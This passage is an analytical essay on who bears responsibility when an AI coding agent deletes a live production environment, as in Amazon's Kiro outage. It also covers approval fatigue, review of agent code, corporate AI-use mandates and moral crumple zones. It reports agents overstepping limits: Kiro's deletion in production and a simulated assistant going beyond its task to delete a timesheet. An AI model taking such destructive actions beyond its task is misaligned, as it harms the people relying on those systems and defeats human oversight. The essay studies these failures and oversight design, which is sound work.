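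An agent can't take an employee's share of the blame either. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that practices such as progressive discipline assume a person who persists over time and changes with experience. It also warns against treating an agent's good record as evidence of character. A company might sensibly give an employee wider permissions after a year of careful work, but an agent's record shows only how it performs under familiar conditions.

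Permitting an action is different from instructing someone to do it, as lending a car shows. If you lend your car to a competent friend who then speeds, you are not normally to blame, although you would be if you had known that the friend was drunk. Unlike the friend, an AI agent can't take over responsibility for what it does, so the person who granted the permissions can't pass the blame to it. People have to decide how much of the blame belongs to that person and how much to the agent's maker.

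A dog acts on its own and can't be morally responsible, so people ask whether its owner should have kept it on a lead. An agent's role is like a lead because somebody chooses what it allows before knowing what the agent will do. This makes the dog the most useful of the four comparisons, but the comparison leaves out the vendor because nobody designed the dog. An owner also gets to know a dog over years, while a vendor can change the model behind an agent in an update. Matthias imagines a version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child, and he asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

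### Whether anyone is responsible

Matthias argues that sometimes nobody is responsible. A machine that learns while it operates can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict. His example is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. If nobody had enough control over the machine, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what it did. He calls this the responsibility gap.

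The argument only partly fits coding agents. As Lasser-Chere and colleagues note, a deployed agent's model doesn't keep changing as the agent works, although its commands can still be hard to predict. More importantly, the argument from permission is at least right that people can limit what an agent can affect even if they can't predict what it will do. Somebody could have made sure that AWS would block a deletion, even though nobody could have known exactly which command Kiro would generate.

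Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- **Culpability.** Everyone involved may have a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. An administrator may not have expected an agent to use the role, while the engineer didn't know how broad it was. Bureaucracies had this "problem of many hands" long before AI.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their actions to one another. An engineer who doesn't know why the agent chose a deletion can give colleagues only part of the story.
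- **Public accountability.** Public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens. This would matter if a government office ran the agent.
- **Active responsibility.** People don't recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. If administrators expect engineers to check their roles and engineers expect administrators to do it, nobody checks.

A gap in active responsibility seems to fit the December outage best, because someone could have prevented it by narrowing a role's permissions or requiring a second approval.

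Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions, but reply that it is far from clear what counts as reasonable precautions with AI. This reply is weaker in the Kiro case because, according to the Financial Times, AWS would normally have required a second person's approval, so its engineers already had a standard of care. The question is why nobody applied it to Kiro's changes.

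*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* also rejects Matthias's claim, and opposes both those who would halt AI because of the supposed gap and those who would try to bridge it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further, arguing that AI leaves too many people responsible. On this view, people are morally answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a lorry driver who kills a child purely through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation.

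In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when fog seems to clear, and Dan fits the car with tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car crashes, which neither choice alone would have caused. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. If so, the fractions that the Shapley value assigns don't measure how much each person must answer for, and Amazon can't clear Kiro's developers by showing that somebody misconfigured a role.

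Being answerable for an outage is less than being to blame for it, which may not satisfy customers who ask whose fault it was. Kiener leaves room for blame if people's answers reveal a fault. In blameless postmortems, people also explain what happened, but their explanations are not meant to lead to blame. Calling an outage "user error" picks out one person. Kiener admits that it may be impossible to hold everyone to account, but says it would be unjust to pick out a few people arbitrarily.

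### Whether all responsibility lies with the people who configure agents

Lasser-Chere and colleagues recommend "anchoring responsibility entirely to the humans who configure the operational parameters". They argue that holding an agent accountable leaves no one accountable, because the agent can't bear accountability. They would also call what Kiro did "output selection" rather than say it "decided" to delete anything. They think every such output should be traceable to a named person who answers for it. Two of the three work for Redpanda, which has developed a system for controlling agents.

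Blaming the agent alone leaves nobody to answer for the outage. But the people who configured the agent don't necessarily bear all the responsibility, because it may ignore limits that they set properly.

Baum and colleagues make the best objection. In their account, the person in charge specifies the agent's purposes, what it may do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand control back to a human. That person then reviews what the agent did and revises the limits. They must answer for any harm they were supposed to guard against, but are open to blame only if they were careless. If they set sensible limits and the agent didn't follow them, the provider must answer for that failure. Suppose Ben had told the agent never to touch production, and it did so anyway. Ben would still owe an explanation for the outage, but so would the provider, because its agent didn't follow instructions.

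Baum and colleagues also recognise that employers restrict which limits a person can set on an agent. Chloe configured her agent only in the sense that she chose the one role available. Holding her entirely responsible would place too little blame on the people who made it the only option.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues could reply that vendors and managers configure agents too. That would answer the objection, but "the humans who configure" would then include nearly everyone in the table above, so the phrase would no longer help decide who is responsible. Their demand for a named person behind every output is also risky, because a company would find it easiest to name the operator, whose session is attached to all of the agent's commands. The operator could then become the moral crumple zone that Lasser-Chere and colleagues want to avoid.

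Baum and colleagues consider only one person overseeing an agent and set aside cases in which several people share the task. The December outage was probably such a case, because the engineer who started Kiro may not have written the role or decided that agents would inherit permissions. Still, if each person who made one of these choices had a duty to guard against such a deletion, each owes an explanation, and so do Kiro's developers.

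## When approving an agent's action earns the blame

Someone who grants a role allows many commands in advance, without knowing which ones an agent will generate. An approval usually concerns one command and comes while there is still time to stop it, so it looks like much better grounds for blame. An engineer who clicked "allow" when an agent was about to delete a live environment seems at least partly at fault for the outage, provided they saw what the agent was about to do and could realistically have refused.

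### From prompt to click

Suppose Ana's agent has generated the command to rebuild the order-tracking page. The harness pauses and displays the command. Ana has to read it, work out what it would do, compare that with what she asked for, and allow or deny it. If she allows it, the harness runs it.

Approval can become a formality when there are too many prompts. In March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who found that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

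An approval prompt may also omit information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects. Someone who approves a routine-looking setup script authorises whatever code is inside it, and a command to rebuild an environment may not show that the environment is live.

Habit makes this worse. Long before coding agents, researchers found that people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and that many Android users barely noticed or understood permission requests. Earlier aviation research documented automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much.

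Many users eventually switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 105 of 290 incident reports in which user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval.

### A year of prompts in numbers

Suppose Ana gets 200 approval prompts a day, which fits the "dozens or hundreds" of daily decisions described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve each of 18 actions took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action. At that speed, Ana would spend about 27 minutes a day on prompts. If she took a minute over each, she would need three hours and 20 minutes.

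Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure). Ana will see one about every five working days, or 44 in a year of 220 working days. If she catches 13.6 percent of them, the rate Anthropic measured in the test described below, she will stop 6 and approve 38.

A far better reviewer, who caught 90 percent, would still approve four or five of the 44 dangerous commands, and would have only about a 1 percent chance (0.9⁴⁴) of catching them all. Not every dangerous command causes an outage, but a company that blamed people for every dangerous command they approved would eventually blame nearly everyone.

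### Measuring approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". At the time, users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. By August they accepted 97 percent, which Anthropic took as a sign that many were clicking by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer in Ana's position would approve 99.9 percent. The fact that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented is stronger evidence, although people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another.

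A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, though it allowed six that testers had refused.

The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but not why they approved most of the dangerous commands from the start. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing prompts with its classifier, so engineers working on their own company's production systems may well do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves,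 which is good advice only if they read those prompts more carefully than the testers did.

With experience, many users stop answering approval prompts. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* puts the figure for experienced users above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it.

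Yan's participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of these extra actions, and 12 of those people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. In another group, a model screened the actions first and cut the prompts from 18 to 10. That group approved 46 percent of the extra actions, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter.

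Developers describe their own habits more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them, and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, which is some reason to expect them to take more care before approving a deletion in production.

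*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, at 70 percent compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests it isn't only due to heavy users hearing of more incidents and clicking through more prompts.

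### How people review agents' code

Peer review should be a stronger check than an approval prompt. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, however, agents' pull requests received a review slightly more often than people's (71 percent compared with 65 percent).

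However, humans reviewed 8 percent of the reviewed agent changes without any AI involvement, compared with 25 percent of the reviewed human changes. The shares of pull requests with at least one human reviewer were almost equal, at 30 percent for agents and 31 percent for people. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix an error, compared with less than 2 percent on human changes.

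Other studies give mixed evidence on how closely people review agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that projects review a smaller share of agent changes than of human ones, though that share is rising, and accept agent changes faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds faster acceptance, but more comments on the work of four of the five agents studied. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code.

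Fast acceptance could mean careless reviewing or easy tasks, and more comments could mean closer scrutiny or more faults. Neither approval speed nor comment count shows whether a reviewer understood a change well enough to be blamed for approving it.

### An experiment with fewer options

An approval prompt usually offers one action, which the operator can accept or refuse. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how narrowing people's options affects their sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that flew itself until it ran into trouble, such as bad weather. They then saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

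The AI never removed the correct action, but in the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, "the system" and its developer were.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt less able to understand the crash and less like they had caused it. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in how responsible the groups with two, four and six options felt. The one-option group also made better and faster decisions, because the AI had left them only the correct action.

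Judgements of the developer did not change between groups, but the one-option and six-option groups differed significantly in how responsible they considered the AI. The detailed results show this difference, although the abstract reports no change for either the AI or the developer. Overall, participants held the two equally responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that people treated the AI as a moral agent, which it is not under most philosophical theories. But some participants may have meant only that the AI caused the outcome, as people do when they call faulty brakes "responsible" for a crash.

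An approval prompt most resembles the one-option condition, so an engineer who clicks "allow" may not feel very responsible. But refusing a rebuild keeps the page up, whereas rejecting everything didn't save the drone. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

Feeling responsible is also a poor guide to being responsible. Participants could not have prevented the final crash, yet those with several options felt more responsible for it than those with one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make overseers feel responsible without giving them real control. The participants were novices in a simulation, and nobody asked them about the organisation that deployed the drone, though that organisation might have deserved much of the blame.

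### Four conditions for blaming an approver

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets conditions for holding an overseer responsible that are similar to the control and knowledge Matthias requires. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) adds that the person must believe they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), people need both the ability and the authority to intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also include the time and resources an organisation provides, and warn against giving overseers responsibility "but not the agency, to prevent harm".

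For someone approving an agent's action, these come down to information, time, competence and the power to refuse.

Suppose Ana's company requires a second engineer to approve deletions in production, much as Amazon began requiring peer review after the December outage. Omar receives a request that the agent has summarized as "Refresh the order-page environment to correct its configuration." He approves it after ten seconds, and the page goes down.

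| Condition | Omar is open to blame if | He has a good excuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The request showed that the command would delete live servers | He could see only the summary |
| Time | He had ten minutes and used ten seconds | His manager expected him to clear 40 requests before lunch |
| Competence | He runs similar environments and knows what a rebuild does | The company assigned him the review although he had only ever worked on payment software |
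| Power to refuse | A refusal would have stopped the rebuild | His manager routinely overruled refusals |

If Omar met all four conditions, he shares the blame with Ana, even though she started the agent. If he didn't meet one of them, his share depends on who was responsible for that. Not having seen the full command is no excuse if it was one click away, and if he didn't know what a rebuild does, he could have said so. But if his company buried a production deletion among dozens of trivial requests, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the process. The low catch rates in Anthropic's test support this, because it is unfair to blame Omar for falling short of a standard that most people in his position couldn't meet.

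For permanent approvals, the conditions apply to the moment the person set the rule. An engineer who clicks "don't ask again" won't get to review a deletion three weeks later. But they may have had plenty of time to consider the rule, and they can be blamed if they could see how much it covered.

Public evidence doesn't show whether the engineer in the Kiro case met these conditions. Amazon's account raises doubts about the first, since an engineer who thought their role had narrower permissions could have read a deletion prompt carefully and still believed the deletion was harmless.

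### Whether a signature must carry responsibility

These conditions may seem too lenient. If Omar can escape blame by saying he was busy, his approval is worthless to colleagues who went ahead because they took it to mean that somebody had checked. On this view, a reviewer who can't check an action should refuse to approve it, and one who approves it anyway has misled people. The prospect of blame also gives reviewers a reason to read carefully.

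*The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar argument about people who start autonomous systems. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon chose to do so and could foresee that it might make mistakes, so the commander can be blamed if it kills the wrong person. Omar, likewise, didn't have to click "approve", and he knew that agents make mistakes.

The argument works well against a reviewer who had the time and information to check but didn't bother, and less well against one who lacked them. Omar knows that some request will be bad, but not which one. If that were enough to blame him, he could avoid blame only by refusing every request, and the company would soon replace him. The threat of blame may persuade Omar to use the time he has, but he still can't check commands that he can't see or has no time to read.

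Baum and colleagues take a middle position, in which Omar could owe an explanation without being at fault. His employer has its own duty to assign a competent overseer, and the provider has a duty to supply an agent that people can oversee. They also argue that token oversight doesn't fulfil anyone's duty.

Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone can oversee an agent by approving each action, because checking every action properly would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They prefer limits set in advance. If those limits required Omar's approval only for production deletions, and he was told which servers would be affected and had enough time to check them, he could reasonably bear much of the responsibility for what he approved. It would also help if the company stated what his signature meant, for example that he had read the command and confirmed which environment it would delete.

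### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal provision to refer explicitly to a cognitive bias.

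The duty is modest because it requires people to be aware of the bias but not to reduce it. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that awareness may not help much, since developers who knew of problems with agents were no more careful, although knowing about an incident is different from knowing about one's own bias.

The duty also falls on the provider, although some causes of automation bias lie with the organisation using the system. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must separately assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the awareness rule would be hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision often requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided.

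These rules probably do not cover most coding tools. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is on a list covering areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An agent that repairs a shop's order-tracking page would not normally qualify, so Article 14 would not require its provider to warn Ana or Omar about automation bias.

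## Company mandates to use AI tools

Omar could at least refuse a single request, but an employer can limit an engineer's freedom to avoid AI tools altogether. In the months around the Kiro outage, Amazon and several other large companies were pressing their staff to use AI, and some counted how often they used it. If an engineer uses an agent because the company wants it used, and the agent deletes something important, part of the blame seems to move to the company, and how much depends on what the company asked for.

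### Amazon's target and its preference for Kiro

Amazon gave its clearest instruction in November 2025, a few weeks before the outage. In a memo reported in Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), Dave Treadwell, who runs the store's technology, and Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at AWS, made Kiro the company's "recommended AI-native development tool". Engineers could keep the tools they had, but Amazon did not plan to support any more from other companies. It had already told staff in October not to use OpenAI's Codex. Amazon confirmed the memo was real. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that the company later gave in to requests for Codex and Claude.

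The Financial Times reported the better-known demand, a target for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The target is mild for individual developers, since one in five could ignore AI altogether and the others could comply by asking it one coding question a week.

Amazon's retail division separately wants 80 percent of its roughly 2,100 engineering teams to adopt "AI-native practices", and about 60 percent had done so by February 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026). The same internal document contains much harder goals, including for most teams to triple the speed at which they release software. People Matters reports that Amazon's most senior leaders follow the teams' progress.

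Developers also had reasons to do more than the weekly minimum. The Information reported that an internal system, Clarity, records how often employees use AI tools. Managers can see how often someone uses Kiro, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Much Are You Using Our AI?*, and promotion reviews in one supply-chain team ask how the candidate has used AI. Since the third quarter of 2025, Ring, Amazon's home-security business, has required everyone applying for promotion to describe their use of AI, as Fortune (2025) reported and a spokesperson confirmed.

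### KiroRank

Some Amazon employees built a leaderboard, KiroRank, which ranked colleagues by their use of Kiro. Heavy users could earn badges that appeared beside their names in the company directory. Some staff gave agents needless tasks to climb the ranking, a habit called "tokenmaxxing" after the tokens, or units of text, that AI models process. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

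Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026. Its internal announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of making people aware of what AI could do. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Treadwell told staff that it was closed because it had pushed up costs, although people had created it with "good intentions".

In Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026), a spokesperson said that a group of employees had built KiroRank, which was "not a formal or approved tool" and "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". This is a fair defence against the charge that Amazon's leaders designed a silly contest, but it doesn't explain why an employee would fake AI use after hearing in a performance review that they used it too little. Enjoyment was a motive as well as fear, since the same employee called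 gaming the system "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

Amazon also said that it does not require teams to use AI, but outlets report the rest of its statement differently. Mediaweek reports that Amazon said it does not track teams' usage, which is hard to reconcile with Clarity. Tech Newsday reports that Amazon said only that it does not track usage *as a performance metric*. That could be true even if managers look at the numbers and form opinions, as some employees believed they did. "Managers are looking at it," one told the Financial Times, as quoted in Retail Systems' *Amazon employees ‘inflate AI usage’ numbers with unnecessary tasks*.

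Most tokenmaxxing probably wastes only money and computing capacity. But Retail Systems describes staff inflating their usage with MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents that can start code deployments. Running such an agent on pointless work puts production at risk for no benefit, though no outage is known to have started this way.

Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which counts AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. This is a better sign of useful work than token use. Gaming it could also be more dangerous, because an employee would have to put unnecessary changes into production. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding independently verified task completion relative to its cost. One of the four works at Amazon. Their evidence comes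 from theory and simulations, not a real workplace, but the emphasis on verification is sensible because code can ship and still be faulty.

### What a quota does to people's behaviour

A mandate can be partly to blame for an outage only if it changes what people do. The best evidence that it does comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company given the pseudonym MedTech Corp. In the first month after the company released an internal AI assistant, only 14.8 percent of employees tried it. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month, and fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2 percent of their average monthly pay.

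The mandate got people to try the assistant, with 31.2 percent of employees using it for the first time in the mandate's first month. But of the employees who used it, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. Activity surged as each month's deadline approached. Gong and colleagues, who had the text of every query, found that 31 percent of queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

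After complaints that 200 was too many, headquarters halved the target in July 2025. Some branches told their staff at once, others months later, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. This let Gong and colleagues compare branches under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, roughly 26 of them repeated or off-task. Useful queries hardly changed, and salespeople's monthly sales rose by 7 percent.

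These employees were asking a chatbot questions, so a pointless query couldn't delete anything. But the result shows that a quota can make people use AI when they otherwise wouldn't, and that managers may not notice. Headquarters did not look at the queries before changing the target. Amazon's weekly target was much looser, and its developers may have wanted to use AI anyway, so the target may have affected them far less.

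### Mandates at other companies

Meta told employees in November 2025 that it would review their "AI-driven impact" starting in 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the policy was in force by February. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that Meta and Uber track token use in performance reviews, which measures how much employees use AI rather than the results they get from it.

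A Meta employee also built a token leaderboard, "Claudeonomics". According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, it closed in April 2026. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had defended heavy token use. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Roytburg (2026) reports Bosworth's claim that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive. One excellent engineer's results are poor evidence of what happens when everyone else feels obliged to keep up.

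Microsoft executive Julia Liuson told staff in a 2025 email that AI use should be an important part of judging their performance, according to Asia Business Daily. The backlash against tokenmaxxing has not ended such policies. In November 2026, Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* quoted a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to use a specific number of tokens.

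### Rules that make the engineer answer for the output

A company can also have a rule that engineers are responsible for whatever they submit, even if an AI tool wrote it. Kiro's vendor similarly warns users that they are responsible for all the tool's actions. Under this rule, engineers have a reason to check the work, and colleagues know whom to ask about it. It also stops people from using "the AI wrote it" as an excuse for code they never read.

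The rule becomes less fair when a company mandates AI use, because the company makes that decision while the engineer answers for the results. Futurism criticized Amazon for this, calling its 80 percent target "nothing short of a mandate" and predicting that employees would always take the blame. The first claim is exaggerated, since an engineer can meet the target by using AI once a week and still do nearly everything by hand. The prediction is more accurate, because Amazon blamed "user error" for both the Kiro outage and the store outage that involved an AI tool.

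Under the senior sign-off rule that Amazon denied introducing, a senior engineer would answer for a junior colleague's AI-assisted changes, even though neither may have chosen the tool. That would be reasonable if managers gave the senior engineer enough time to review the changes, but much less so if they also expected the team to triple its releases.

### How far a mandate shifts the blame

The simplest case against a mandate is that more use of agents means more chances for one to delete something. But the agents are also replacing work that people would have done, and people delete things too. Suppose Ana's company has 10,000 repair sessions a week and agents handle 40 percent of them. With the invented rates used earlier, 4 destructive acts per 10,000 sessions for agents and 1 for people, the company can expect 2.2 destructive acts a week:

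4,000 × 4/10,000 + 6,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2

If a mandate doubles the agents' share to 80 percent, the expected number rises to 3.4, and the mandate accounts for 1.2 of that, or about a third. If agents and people had the same rate, the total would stay at 1 a week unless the mandate also led people to make more changes. So the argument depends on the same missing figures as Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage.

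A mandate can also leave an engineer less free to refuse, and responsibility traditionally requires a suitable alternative. One Amazon employee described "so much pressure" to use the tools, and job cuts can make refusing feel risky. But an engineer can use AI without letting an agent repair a production system. Ana could meet a weekly target by having the agent write tests, and still do the rebuild herself. Her excuse would be much stronger if her manager had told her to use the agent for the rebuild, or had criticised her for doing similar work by hand.

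The most serious charge against managers is that they could have foreseen the errors. An engineer may know only about their own agent, but whoever sets a target for thousands of developers can expect some of them to use agents carelessly. At least one senior AWS employee thought the outages were foreseeable. According to Fortune (2026), Treadwell admitted in March 2026 that safeguards for generative AI were incomplete, less than four months after signing the memo promoting Kiro. That doesn't prove Treadwell knew of the gap in November, but someone who recommends a tool to a whole company has good reason to ask what safeguards it needs.

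Amazon could convincingly reply that a usage target doesn't require anyone to use a broad role or skip a review. It could have had every developer use Kiro daily and still blocked agents from deleting anything in production. In Lichtenberg's *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026), Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for agentic AI at AWS, recommends a sandbox, a controlled environment where agents can fail safely before they touch production. A company with a good sandbox could encourage heavy use at little risk to its customers.

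Even if Amazon's target for AI use did not cause the outage, the leaders who set it may still be to blame. They controlled both the safeguards and the push to use Kiro, while the engineer who started Kiro probably controlled neither. The more firmly a company pushes a tool, the stronger its duty to make ordinary use of that tool safe. If engineers could let Kiro change production without a second approval, Amazon's push for Kiro makes the lack of that safeguard harder to excuse.

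### Evidence that would link a mandate to an outage

Several kinds of evidence could show whether Amazon's pressure contributed to the December outage:

- **Dates.** The memo recommending Kiro came before the outage, but it is unclear whether the 80 percent target did. KiroRank was probably too late, because Amazon described it in June 2026 as "recently created".
- **The engineer's reasons.** A message from a manager asking for more use of Kiro, or the engineer's own statement in the postmortem, would be the most direct evidence.
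- **Earlier usage.** If the engineer had been using Kiro every day by choice, the pressure probably made little difference. If they had rarely used it until a manager complained, it probably mattered.
- **Comparisons between teams.** If teams adopted a target at different times, Amazon could compare their outages before and after, much as Gong and colleagues compared branches. This would show whether targets raise the number of outages, but not whether one caused the failure of Cost Explorer.

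There appears to be no published evidence of this kind for the December outage. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't mention the target. Press accounts such as Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describe both the target and the outage, but don't show that the engineer used Kiro because of the target.

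## Why people near the machine get blamed: moral crumple zones

The engineer who started an agent is more directly connected to an outage than a manager who set a target for AI use. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in the engineer's position often take more blame than their control over the system justifies. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

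### Shared control, undivided responsibility

Elish develops the argument mainly from aviation. Software now controls an airliner for most of a flight, and on some aircraft it can override the pilot. But an American regulation, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the plane. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. If the pilot then fails to recover the plane, the failure is the pilot's alone, at least on paper.

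People are bad at taking over suddenly, though. Their attention drops while the software does the work, and they lose skills they rarely use. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and objects only that control has spread to software, designers and managers while responsibility has stayed with the person in the cockpit. This can happen without anyone intending it, because "human error" usually means the operator's error, although designers' errors are human errors too.

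An approval prompt can work like the autopilot rule. If a coding agent asks before deleting something and the engineer clicks "allow", the agent has done what its maker specified, and the engineer looks like the only one who failed.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water. They switched off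 the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error". A presidential commission described systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

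In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

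French investigators blamed a combination of the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

The operators' mistakes helped cause both accidents, and Elish doesn't deny it. But the people who designed the control room, or decided when to replace the sensors, had more time to think and better information.

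Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The New York Times attributed this to a "computer mistake", and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians escaped blame partly because they couldn't have known about the fault, and partly because the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to appear mostly in the period right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

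### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). The emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car might have stopped it, but was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Tempe's police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

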